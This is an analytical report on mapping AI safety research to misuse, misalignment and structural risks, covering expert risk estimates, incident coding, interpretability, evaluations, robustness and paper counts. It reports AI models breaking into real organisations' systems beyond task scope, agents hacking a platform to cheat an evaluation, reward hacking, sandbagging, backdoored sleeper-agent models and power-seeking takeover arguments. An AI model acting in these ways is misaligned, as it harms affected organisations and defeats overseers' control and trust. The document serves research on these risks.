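Misalignment gets zero in that table partly because of how the categories were selected. The Delphi list has a separate category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. It missed the top five because Saeri and colleagues ranked categories by mean severity, but the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17 percent, higher than for false information. The points depend on which categories are included, even when the experts' estimates stay the same. Adding this category as a sixth would give misalignment about 16 points before any coder made a choice, and would cut dangerous capabilities from 24 points to 20. Removing competitive dynamics from the original five, as step one recommends, would raise dangerous capabilities from 24 points to 29.

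A deeper problem is that the total of 89.9 is correct only if no catastrophe appears under two headings. Suppose that dangerous capabilities and weapons cover exactly the same catastrophes. Counted once, these have a 21.5 percent chance, so the total falls to 68.9 and the two categories' joint share falls from 47 points to 31.

Scaling also removes the overall level of risk, so the points would stay the same if every chance of catastrophe halved. Nor do the points reflect how bad a catastrophe is once it passes the threshold. The study's top level runs from a million deaths to human extinction, so a category with few points could still contain most of the extinction risk. The points are therefore useful for showing how much a crosswalk matters, but they are poor targets for a research budget.

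#### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Going by the experts' averages, out of 1,000 possible versions of the next five years, 215 would include a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, 210 one from weapons and cyberattacks, 180 one from power centralization, 166 one from competitive dynamics, and 128 one from false information. The number of versions with at least one catastrophe depends on how much these groups overlap.

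| Assumption | Formula | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | The largest of the five | 21.5% |
| Independence | 1 − (0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872) | 63.0% |
| No overlap | The sum of the five | 89.9% |

**Complete overlap** means that the other four catastrophes happen only in the 215 versions that already have one from dangerous capabilities. This gives the lowest possible chance of at least one catastrophe, because those 215 versions count whether or not the other four happen.

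**No overlap** means that no version has more than one of the catastrophes. The five groups then cover 899 versions, the most they can, so this case gives the upper limit on the chance. If the sum exceeds 100 percent, the upper limit is 100 percent. Adding the sixth category would take the sum to about 107 percent.

**Independence** means that one catastrophe happening does not change the probability of the others. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 1 − 0.215, or 0.785, and the other four numbers in the brackets are calculated the same way. The product of all five is 0.370, which is the chance that none of the catastrophes happens, so the chance of at least one is 0.630.

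Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong. If catastrophes tend to occur together, as Saeri and colleagues expect, the combined figure is below 63 percent. Knowing how much even one pair of categories overlaps can change the estimate considerably. If dangerous capabilities and weapons cover the same catastrophes, for example, the upper limit drops from 89.9 to 68.9 percent, and the estimate under independence drops from 63 to 53 percent.

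The limits apply to any one person who holds these five beliefs, but perhaps nobody on the panel does, since each figure is the average of a different group of experts. Survey designers who want to know the chance of at least one catastrophe should ask experts for it directly.

### Step four: keep an "other" row

Without an "other" row, coders put cases that don't fit into the nearest row, which makes the named risks look larger than they are. The "other" row can be large. In the 2020 survey of existential scenarios, "other scenarios" had a higher median than any named scenario.

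It helps to have separate rows for "other" and "unclear", which Slattery and colleagues merged in their causal taxonomy. A risk under "other" shows that the list lacks a row, while an "unclear" one needs more reading. Of 1,612 entries, the team coded 1,390, but they did set aside 135 that had too little information and discarded 87 that didn't meet their definition of a risk.

A category may also be impossible to rate. The Delphi study included the welfare of AI systems, but its severity scale had no place for harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the human rights column, and many found this hard. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their charts and warned that a low score didn't mean the risk was unimportant. A crosswalk should mark such a category "not rated" and leave it out of the sums.

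### Step five: run real events through the list

Classifying events under the list's rows reveals overlaps, where an event fits two rows, and gaps, where it fits none. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, includes automatically generated labels from the MIT taxonomy for its incidents. Labeling even a few cases by hand is slower but shows where the definitions fail.

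A good test case comes from 2026, when Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were given a simulated target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents and called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said they involved both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

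By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The July account had relied on what the models wrote about being in a simulation. Researchers then replayed parts of one incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous.

The July account describes a mistake, since the system supposedly didn't know it was doing harm, while the September account describes misalignment. Only the evidence about what the models had understood changed between the two accounts, so a label for an incident should record when and why it was assigned.

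The attributes describe these incidents somewhat better. No person intended harm to the organisations, and Anthropic found no sign that a model had goals beyond its task. Both the safeguards around the system and its own conduct failed. Each incident involved one actor, and the damage took hours rather than years. No row in the table under step two has this combination, so the list needs a new row for an AI system that does serious harm while pursuing a task someone gave it.

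A related case shows why "what fails" should be a separate question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as was their normal practice at the time. The case belongs in the same new row, but it did not result from a misconfiguration, so the model's conduct and the decision to allow access must explain more of what happened.

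These incidents fit two categories in the Delphi list, dangerous capabilities and the one for AI systems with conflicting goals. Although they involved real break-ins, they don't properly fit the weapons and cyberattacks category, because nobody was using the models as a weapon against those organisations.

Real events can test only the risks on the list that have already occurred. For the rest, historical parallels are a weak substitute. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, and a coder who uses this comparison must at least specify who would act, how fast, and what would have to fail.

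### How fine the list should be

Splitting categories usually reduces overlap. The category "weapons and cyberattacks", for instance, ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools, so two experts who rate it may be rating different risks.

But fine-grained lists grow quickly. If the first two questions in step two have four possible answers each, and the others have two each, there are 64 combinations. An expert who rated all of them under both of the Delphi study's assumptions about the future would have to fill in 128 probability distributions, compared with 48 for the existing 24 categories. That matters because tired experts give careless answers or drop out. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem with 65 capabilities and 32 scenarios, which make 2,080 pairs to assess. They said they stopped at 13 capabilities because they lacked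 the person-hours.

Fine-grained lists also leave cells empty. A sample of 100 papers spread over 64 cells averages fewer than two per cell, so an empty cell may mean that a risk is neglected or just that the sample is small.

A reasonable compromise is to split a category only where the split changes which research would help. Cyberattacks by people and cyberattacks by AI systems acting alone deserve separate rows, because vetting users does little to prevent the second kind. Attacks on banks and attacks on hospitals can probably share a row. Experts can then rate eight or ten broad rows while coders label research more finely. When in doubt, coders should choose the finer label, because two labels are easy to merge later, but splitting one means rereading all the papers.

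## How interpretability, evaluations and robustness each bear on several risks

In a table that maps research agendas to risks, a tick shows only that someone considered the research relevant to that risk. A better entry traces a *route* from the research to the risk by stating the research result, the safeguard or decision it changes, and why that change lowers the risk.

### How to fill a cell

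The cell for interpretability and misuse rests on a series of steps. Researchers find that a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) differ between harmful and harmless requests. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses those numbers to tell the two kinds of request apart. An AI company runs the probe on its users' conversations and blocks the ones the probe flags. Someone trying to write malware then gets less help from the model. Writing out the steps lets a sceptic dispute one of them instead of the whole cell.

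The route also needs a type. It is *direct* if the result is itself a safeguard, or if someone bases a decision about the risk on it. It is *enabling* if the result makes another safeguard work better. It is *speculative* if nobody has yet shown that one of the steps works. "Direct" and "enabling" describe how close the research is to the harm, while "speculative" describes the evidence, so a route can be both enabling and speculative. If a coder wants only one word per cell, they should label such a route "speculative", because it matters more to a reader that a step is unproven than that the route has an additional step.

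The cell should list what else the route depends on. The probe does nothing against a person who runs a stolen copy of the model on their own computers, and it does little if the company ignores the flags.

Finally, the cell needs a sign. It is plus if the work lowers the risk, minus if it raises it, and both if the work can do either. According to Shah and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's activations makes it ignore its safeguards. Other researchers then used the finding to make models resistant to attack more efficiently. This interpretability result could therefore both raise and lower the risk of misuse.

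### Interpretability

Shah and colleagues class interpretability as an enabler and describe six uses for it against misalignment. Developers could use it to check whether a model only appears to share their aims, test whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, trace the cause of a failure, or monitor a model in use. They could also use it to guide red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and to give overseers more information about an answer they have to judge.

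Some of these uses require much more reliable interpretability tools than others. A red team can work with tools that are often wrong, because a bad hint wastes only some time. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, highlighting the words that mattered most to a model could cut the time needed to find a damaging input by 35 percent. Certifying that a model is safe to release takes much more confidence, and they considered interpretability very far from providing it. The cell for interpretability and misalignment therefore contains an enabling route through red teams and a speculative one through certification, and a paper may help with only one of them.

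An assessment of how well an agenda addresses a risk can go out of date within a year. In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that interpretability was still too immature to catch models that fake good behaviour. A year later, researchers at Anthropic were using it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool they used, which is built from two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing. In the audit, the tool found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

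Developers rely on test scores, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse afterwards. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a LessWrong post, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose from 0 to 8 percent when researchers subtracted the activation pattern linked to awareness of being tested. This is an enabling route, in which interpretability corrects an evaluation and the developer can then base its release decision on a more believable score.

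Other tools work directly as safeguards. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Goodfire built probes that detect the signal in real time, and a developer who runs them can stop a cheating model or throw out its results.

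Probes also belong in the misuse column. Shah and colleagues recommend them for spotting malicious users because they are fast, need little computation and are easy to make stricter or more lenient. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Monitoring concepts*, a catalogue page for one research agenda, lists a paper on cost-effective misuse classifiers alongside one on probes for deception. The two applications share a method but need different training examples. A better way of training probes helps with both, but a collection of labelled requests for bioweapon advice helps only against misuse. A coder who sees "probe" in a title should therefore check what the probe detects.

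Misuse can also be detected without using interpretability to read a model's activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If a company can get these results by adding a short instruction, a probe is useful only for the misuse that self-assessment misses.

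Even a 1 percent false positive rate creates a lot of work. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful and the same rates apply. The system would flag 78 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Using the flags to reduce misuse therefore requires staff, or a slower and more accurate system, to check them. Self-assessment includes a priority score for human reviewers, and a probe would need something similar.

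#### The change of priorities at Anthropic

Interpretability researchers have recently moved towards work that could help safety sooner. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Interpretability is useful partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary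 line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving concrete problems directly. Interpretability's route to reducing risk therefore depends on when the work was done. Papers that try to reverse-engineer a whole network mostly have a speculative route to reducing misalignment, while many of the newer papers have a direct or enabling one. Both of Lindsey's reasons above concern misalignment, so the new priorities probably strengthen the misalignment cell more than the misuse cell.

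#### The structural route

Interpretability can do much less to reduce structural risks. Changing any one system would not prevent these harms, so a tool for understanding one model can't be enough unless it changes what many companies, governments or users do.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists a paper whose title presents one form of interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control over society. Interpretability might help if people who understand AI systems better keep making decisions themselves instead of accepting the systems' recommendations. But people may also hand over decisions because their competitors do, and better understanding doesn't change that. The earlier grid left the cell for interpretability and gradual disempowerment empty, and "speculative" seems the right entry for now.

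### Evaluations

Testing what a model can do protects people only if someone acts on the result, so any route from an evaluation to a reduced risk has to include the person who acts. For example, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into a simulated computer network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

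Capability tests help against misuse through how the developer responds to them. AI companies set capability thresholds, levels at which a model would significantly help an attacker, and prepare stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Below the threshold, a company can make what Shah and colleagues call an inability argument, that its model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. Once a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, its developer can hardly make that argument about cyberattacks. The developer then needs safeguards, which the test doesn't provide, and has to show that they work.

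The same test bears on misalignment. If a skilled human can't do serious damage with a model's hacking ability, the model probably can't do it alone either, even if it has bad aims. Shah and colleagues therefore reuse misuse tests in arguments about loss of control. They add that testers must check whether the model can scheme and whether it is sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). A misaligned model has a reason to fail a test if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

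Safety assessments still rely heavily on such arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers, from the evaluation organisation METR, leaned towards agreeing, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. If the reviewers are right, capability tests are among the most important entries in the misalignment column, but they will provide less reassurance as models become more capable.

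If the model didn't deliberately underperform, a low score on a capability evaluation is evidence that it can't do the harm, whether for a user or for its own ends. A high score is evidence that it can, but the developer needs other research to find out what the model would do with that ability.

Governments can also act on the test's results. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cyber defence, had told organisations to reassess their resilience. Stronger defences can reduce misuse without relying on AI companies, because a well-defended hospital is harder to attack even with a model that has no safeguards. A regulator could also require a developer to pass certain tests before releasing a model, though someone would have to write and enforce that rule.

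Evaluations can bear on structural risks by providing shared evidence. Shah and colleagues argue that clear demonstrations of failure create common knowledge on which people can build coordinated solutions. If rival companies and states accept the same facts about what a model can do, they may find it easier to agree on limits. This enabling route is stronger than the one for interpretability, since public bodies already respond to test results. Whether it lowers or raises risk is less certain, because a government that learns how well a rival country's model can hack may decide to limit such models or to get one of its own.

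Testing can also do harm directly. Anthropic explained that the Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 were running without cyber safeguards by design. In July, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Such incidents teach researchers something about misalignment, but they harm the organisations attacked. The cell for evaluations and misalignment therefore needs both a plus and a minus, though the benefit is probably larger than the harm as long as testers keep models away from real systems.

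### Robustness

"Robustness" covers two problems that need partly different research. One is resisting jailbreaks, which enable misuse. Researchers search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, train the model to behave well on them, and repeat the search. This loop, called adversarial training, can reduce misuse directly.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants combined. It compared the system with the reports on its biological weapons classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting help with such weapons, and completed the goal in October 2026, about three months early. The project has an unusually clear user, the team that maintains the classifiers, who can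 use the findings to decide which weaknesses to repair before an attacker finds them.

Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make a model fully resistant to attack. Attackers with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily, despite a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers. The cell should therefore list the other defences the route needs, such as monitoring and vetting users.

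A misaligned model can behave badly without anyone attacking it. It may behave well in every situation its training covered but badly in a rare one the training missed. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then trained the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the models still inserted flaws when they saw "2024".

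The researchers knew the trigger because they had chosen it, but a deceptive model could choose one that they can't produce. For example, it might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a very large number. It can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but researchers can't calculate them. One response is latent adversarial training, which alters the model's activations during training instead of searching for the right text, in the hope of creating the same internal state as the trigger. This technique can also strengthen models against jailbreaks, so a paper on it may belong in both columns.

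A collection of new jailbreak prompts belongs mainly under misuse. Training on the prompts might also reduce misalignment by making a model more reliable in unfamiliar situations generally, but this is speculative until someone tests it. A study of how models behave after long periods of unsupervised work belongs mainly under misalignment, and may do nothing to stop a user determined to misuse the model.

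The structural route, as in the earlier grid, runs through regulators who hold models to loosely worded standards. Shah and colleagues give this as their example of technical work that is also relevant to structural risks. Their example supports only an enabling route, since they expect many of these risks to require new norms or institutions.

Reliability could make some structural risks worse. People are more willing to hand decisions to a system that rarely fails, so a model that behaves well in almost every situation might speed up a gradual loss of human control. Nobody seems to know how strong this effect is, and the cell should record that reliability could either reduce or increase the risk.

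### When safety research raises a risk

An AI system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that is better than humans at virtually all cognitive work.

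An AGI that doesn't share its designers' goals has a reason to take control from humanity if it can, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Aligning the AGI with its operators' goals removes this danger but creates another, since the operators could use it to subjugate everyone else, which they couldn't do with a system that ignored them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that no human deserves to be trusted with so much power.

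Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the dilemma as a trade-off that depends on context and needs empirical study, and they allow that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, leave the risk of misuse unchanged. After examining current techniques and misuse scenarios, they conclude that some influential techniques plausibly make misuse easier. To reduce the risk from aligned AGI, they recommend robustness, AI control (measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) and, especially, good governance.

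#### How techniques differ

Based on this argument, we can ask whether any given technique makes a system serve whoever controls it or limits harm no matter who is in control. The table below applies this question to five techniques from Google DeepMind's plan. It separates outsiders, who use a model through a company's service, from controllers, who can change the model itself. Controllers include the company's leaders, a government that takes the company over, and a thief with a copy of the weights.

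| Technique | Misalignment | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on human judgments of its answers | Lowers the risk if the judgments are good | Depends on whether the judges penalise harmful help | Raises the risk, since controllers choose the judges |
| Training a model to accept correction | Lowers the risk | Little effect if outsiders can't issue corrections | Raises the risk, since the model accepts their corrections |
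| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Little effect on hidden aims | Lowers the risk | Little effect, since controllers can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring a model and limiting its access | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk | Little effect, since controllers can switch the limits off |
| Interpretability | Lowers the risk | Both, as the finding about jailbreaks shows | May raise the risk by making a model easier to steer |

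Most of these entries are judgments, not measurements, of whether a technique raises or lowers a risk. Still, none of the five techniques clearly lowers the risk in the last column. This is consistent with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's emphasis on governance, because laws and oversight can restrain a company's leaders in ways that the company's own software can't.

#### Replies to the trade-off

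The best reply is that alignment need not mean obedience to users. A model that follows a responsible developer's intent will refuse to help a terrorist, because misuse goes against that intent. Good alignment and protection from misuse by outsiders can therefore go together. The reply doesn't help with controllers, because their intent is the problem. A mapping should give outsiders and controllers separate columns, because different research helps against each.

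Another reply is that people can already misuse AI without better alignment. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. If existing models are obedient enough for that, further alignment research may add little to the risk. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks but less so for the seizure of a country, which would require a system that stays loyal through long and complicated tasks. Alignment researchers are trying to achieve that kind of reliability.

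Some critics question whether a misaligned AGI would seek power. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, Sharadin argues that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power does, and that seizing extreme power has drawbacks. They answer that the drawbacks should be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that extreme power does seem to serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, better than moderate power. Other critics expect an AGI to act on a bundle of habits from training rather than on one overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that we should expect an AGI to be able to plan, and that even one that can't may have learned power-seeking habits.

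If these critics are right, alignment research has a smaller benefit, but the negative entries under misuse remain, so the trade-off looks worse.

#### What a table of ticks hides

A table that ticks every risk an alignment technique affects can hide the fact that the technique reduces misalignment risk but increases misuse risk. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover by two-fifths and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5 to 7 percent. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent expects it to fall to 6 percent, a gain of 4 percentage points against a loss of 2. Someone who puts it at 2 percent expects it to fall to 1.2 percent, a gain of 0.8 points against the same loss, so the two disagree about whether to use the technique even though they agree on its effects.

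For this reason, a mapping should keep the signs in their own cells and not cancel a plus in one column against a minus in another. The balance depends on the size of each risk, which the mapping doesn't contain. With types and signs, the grid for the three agendas looks like this:

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Direct, both signs | Direct through probes, enabling through audits, speculative through certification; plus | Speculative, plus |
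| **Evaluations** | Direct, plus | Direct while models lack dangerous abilities; both signs | Enabling, both signs |
| **Robustness** | Direct, plus | Enabling for training methods, speculative for jailbreak prompts; plus | Enabling, both signs |

### How to limit the stories

The main objection to tracing routes is that a long enough story can link almost any work to any risk. For example, researchers make image classifiers harder to fool, armies use the classifiers to read satellite pictures, false alarms become rarer, and the danger of nuclear war falls. No step is absurd, and the story unfolds so persuasively that readers can miss how unlikely it is as a whole. If each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole story has a 24 percent chance.

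We can rule out most such stories by asking who would use the result, what they would decide differently, and which steps nobody has taken yet. The cell for the nuclear example should stay blank. The user would have to be a military command that relies on the classifier in its warning system, and the story doesn't specify one. It is also doubtful that the result would change a decision, since Shah and colleagues note that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

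AISI's hacking test does much better. Its users include the organisations that the National Cyber Security Centre advises, which can use the results to decide how much to spend on defence and where. These organisations still have to find the money and staff to fix their weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Researchers often answer only some of these questions when they describe their own work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the expected benefit of pragmatic interpretability as monitoring and control tools that help with problems such as hidden goals. This description includes a safeguard and a problem but no user. For a team at an AI company, the user is probably a colleague who runs the company's monitors. A university group may have to persuade a company to adopt its tool, and the cell should list that as a missing step.

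The step from a practice task to the real problem is also easy to miss. Nanda and colleagues want interpretability researchers to measure their progress on tasks that stand in for a safety goal. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports this approach but objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice that such a task had stopped tracking the goal. For example, a probe that detects models lying about trivia may not detect a model lying about its plans. Unless someone has checked whether it does, the route from the research to the risk is speculative, even if the probe scores well on trivia.

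Applying the questions too strictly would penalise basic research. In early 2025, a coder who insisted on an existing user might have left the cell for interpretability and misalignment blank, but about a year later auditors were using interpretability tools on a model before its release. Coders should instead use the answers to classify the route. It is direct or enabling if someone already uses the result to make a decision or improve a safeguard. It is speculative if a particular user could do so once others have completed the missing steps, which the coder should list in the cell for later coders to check. If nobody can name a user or a decision, the cell stays empty.

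## Choosing what to count as research and labelling it

A route shows how a piece of research could affect a risk, but not how much research of that kind exists. Measuring the amount requires choosing a unit, such as papers or people, and then deciding which risks each item belongs to. Either choice can make a risk look crowded or neglected.

### Papers, people, money and agendas

For most of its agendas, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists a year's outputs (mostly papers and blog posts) and estimates how many full-time staff work on them. The two measures can give very different pictures:

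| Agenda | What the researchers do | Outputs listed | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret | 44 | 50 to 100 |
| Control | Get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers | 22 | 5 to 50 |
| Safeguards | Build classifiers, monitors and other defences around a finished model | 6 | Over 100 |
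| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for them to be aligned | 6 | 3 |

Sparse coding has seven times as many outputs as safeguards, but safeguards has at least as many staff. This is probably because much of the work on safeguards happens inside AI companies, where a team's main product is a working classifier and a paper is optional. Safeguards has the same number of outputs as the learning-theoretic agenda, despite having more than 30 times the staff.

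**Papers** are the easiest unit to work with because they are public and dated and have abstracts that a coder can label. But counting papers gives one about a toy model the same weight as one about a system that checks millions of conversations. Publication habits also differ by risk. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that companies can publish interpretability research with little worry, whereas some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because attackers could learn from it. A count of papers therefore probably understates work on misuse.

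Counting **people** comes closer to measuring effort, but outsiders can only guess at the numbers. The Shallow Review estimates that 10 to 100 people work on monitoring models' written reasoning. That range is too wide to rank the agenda against most others. One person can also work on several agendas, so the staff figures don't add up to the size of the field.

A funder would most like to compare agendas by **money**, but the figures are rarely public, and the Shallow Review's team doesn't collate the ones that are. For Google DeepMind, the team found only a company-wide figure of £1.3 billion for 2024, which covers far more than safety but leaves out most spending, such as the computing power for its Gemini models. Comparing by money also makes some agendas look large just because their experiments are expensive.

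Agendas are a poor unit for counting research. On the review's *Methodology* page, the team describes them as linked to papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation", and an agenda may be united only by a group of people who work together. Agendas range from Anthropic's tightly organised work on circuits to "iterative alignment" (repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs), which has no leader and, by the team's estimate, more than 500 staff "in some sense". The team also split and merged agendas while writing, which changed the number of agendas without changing the research.

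Anyone asking whether a risk is neglected would ideally count the people or money devoted to it, but they will usually count papers. Looking up staffing for the largest and smallest categories then helps, because a category with few papers but many staff isn't neglected.

### How the Shallow Review was built

The team collected about 3,300 candidate links by searching for preprints that mentioned "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, gathering all papers by some 120 safety researchers, and going through two online forums. A language model then filtered the links and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically left things out, so the team reclassified the filtered links by hand. They also tried to have AI rebuild the list of agendas from the papers, but judged the results not very good.

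They spent about two hours on each entry, then asked ten friends in the field to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Some errors remained. A reader reported that the entry for the company AE Studio gave three outputs the wrong titles, apparently invented by a language model, and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. The links to the three outputs were correct, so the wrong titles wouldn't have affected a count, but labels based on them could have been wrong.

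The 2025 edition has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year and says it also searched harder this time, so most of the increase must come from the search rather than from growth in research. Search terms that suit one risk better than another can distort a comparison between risks in the same way.

The review's scope is a bigger obstacle to a mapping. The team covers technical work meant to stop AI systems from having large unintended effects, and leaves out misuse, policy and strategy, among other topics. A table built from the review would list little work under misuse and even less under structural risks, because the team didn't look for that work.

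Even so, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes some work on misuse. Its entry for *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*, the agenda with over 100 staff, lists monitoring for misuse as one way the work helps. Another entry covers tests of whether models know how to make biological and chemical weapons. The misuse column would therefore contain an arbitrary part of the research on misuse, which is arguably worse than an empty column because readers could mistake it for a measurement.

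The review can list an item in several places. For example, the Google DeepMind paper "Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" appears under both the company and iterative alignment. This helps readers browse, but anyone counting the entries has to remove the duplicates first. The paper also bears on two risks, since sycophancy (flattering users) is a form of misalignment and jailbreaks are a route to misuse.

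### An early count of company papers

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made one of the earlier counts. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into the best-fitting of 11 categories, even if several applied. Improving human feedback was the largest category, with 39 percent of the papers, followed by interpretability with 24 percent. No papers were on control, but that result is out of date. The Shallow Review lists 22 outputs on control for a single year, though from many more organisations.

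The study is still useful as a record of what can go wrong. A bug in the code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version, so Delaney and colleagues issued a corrected one. Stein-Perlman (2024), who shared the study in the LessWrong post *IAPS*, called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper.

In a comment on the post, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said he had checked the study's automated data file against the company's interpretability research. He found that the file omitted about half of it and mislabelled two other papers as interpretability. Delaney replied that the file's labels came from a language model, GPT-4o, and weren't final. The team had reviewed them and moved both papers to other categories.

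The missing papers were a more serious problem, because reviewers can only correct the labels of papers that are in the file. The team had searched the companies' websites and looked for preprints with certain keywords in their titles, but these papers didn't turn up in either search. Conmy listed seven missing papers and posts. Adding them would raise interpretability's share from 24 to 30 percent if nothing else changed. Delaney declined to add them, on the grounds that filling the gaps for one company would make the comparison between companies inconsistent. That was probably right, but it means the 24 percent figure depends on how researchers word their titles.

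The team also had to decide what counted as a paper. They included a set of Anthropic's research updates because the company labelled it a paper on its website, but excluded Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable.

### Labelling 69,290 conference papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) used a much larger count to examine whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. The count covered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025.

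Language models did the labelling in two stages. In the first, a model put each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, because the second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but couldn't recover one that had been dropped. This left 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

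In the second stage, another version of the model followed a longer prompt with worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central the ethics or safety concern was to each paper, and Silva dropped the papers where that concern was only minor. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model also gave each paper a primary subdomain, such as red-teaming or biorisk, from a list of 19 for safety and 20 for ethics. It could also record a secondary subdomain, but the published table counts only the primary one.

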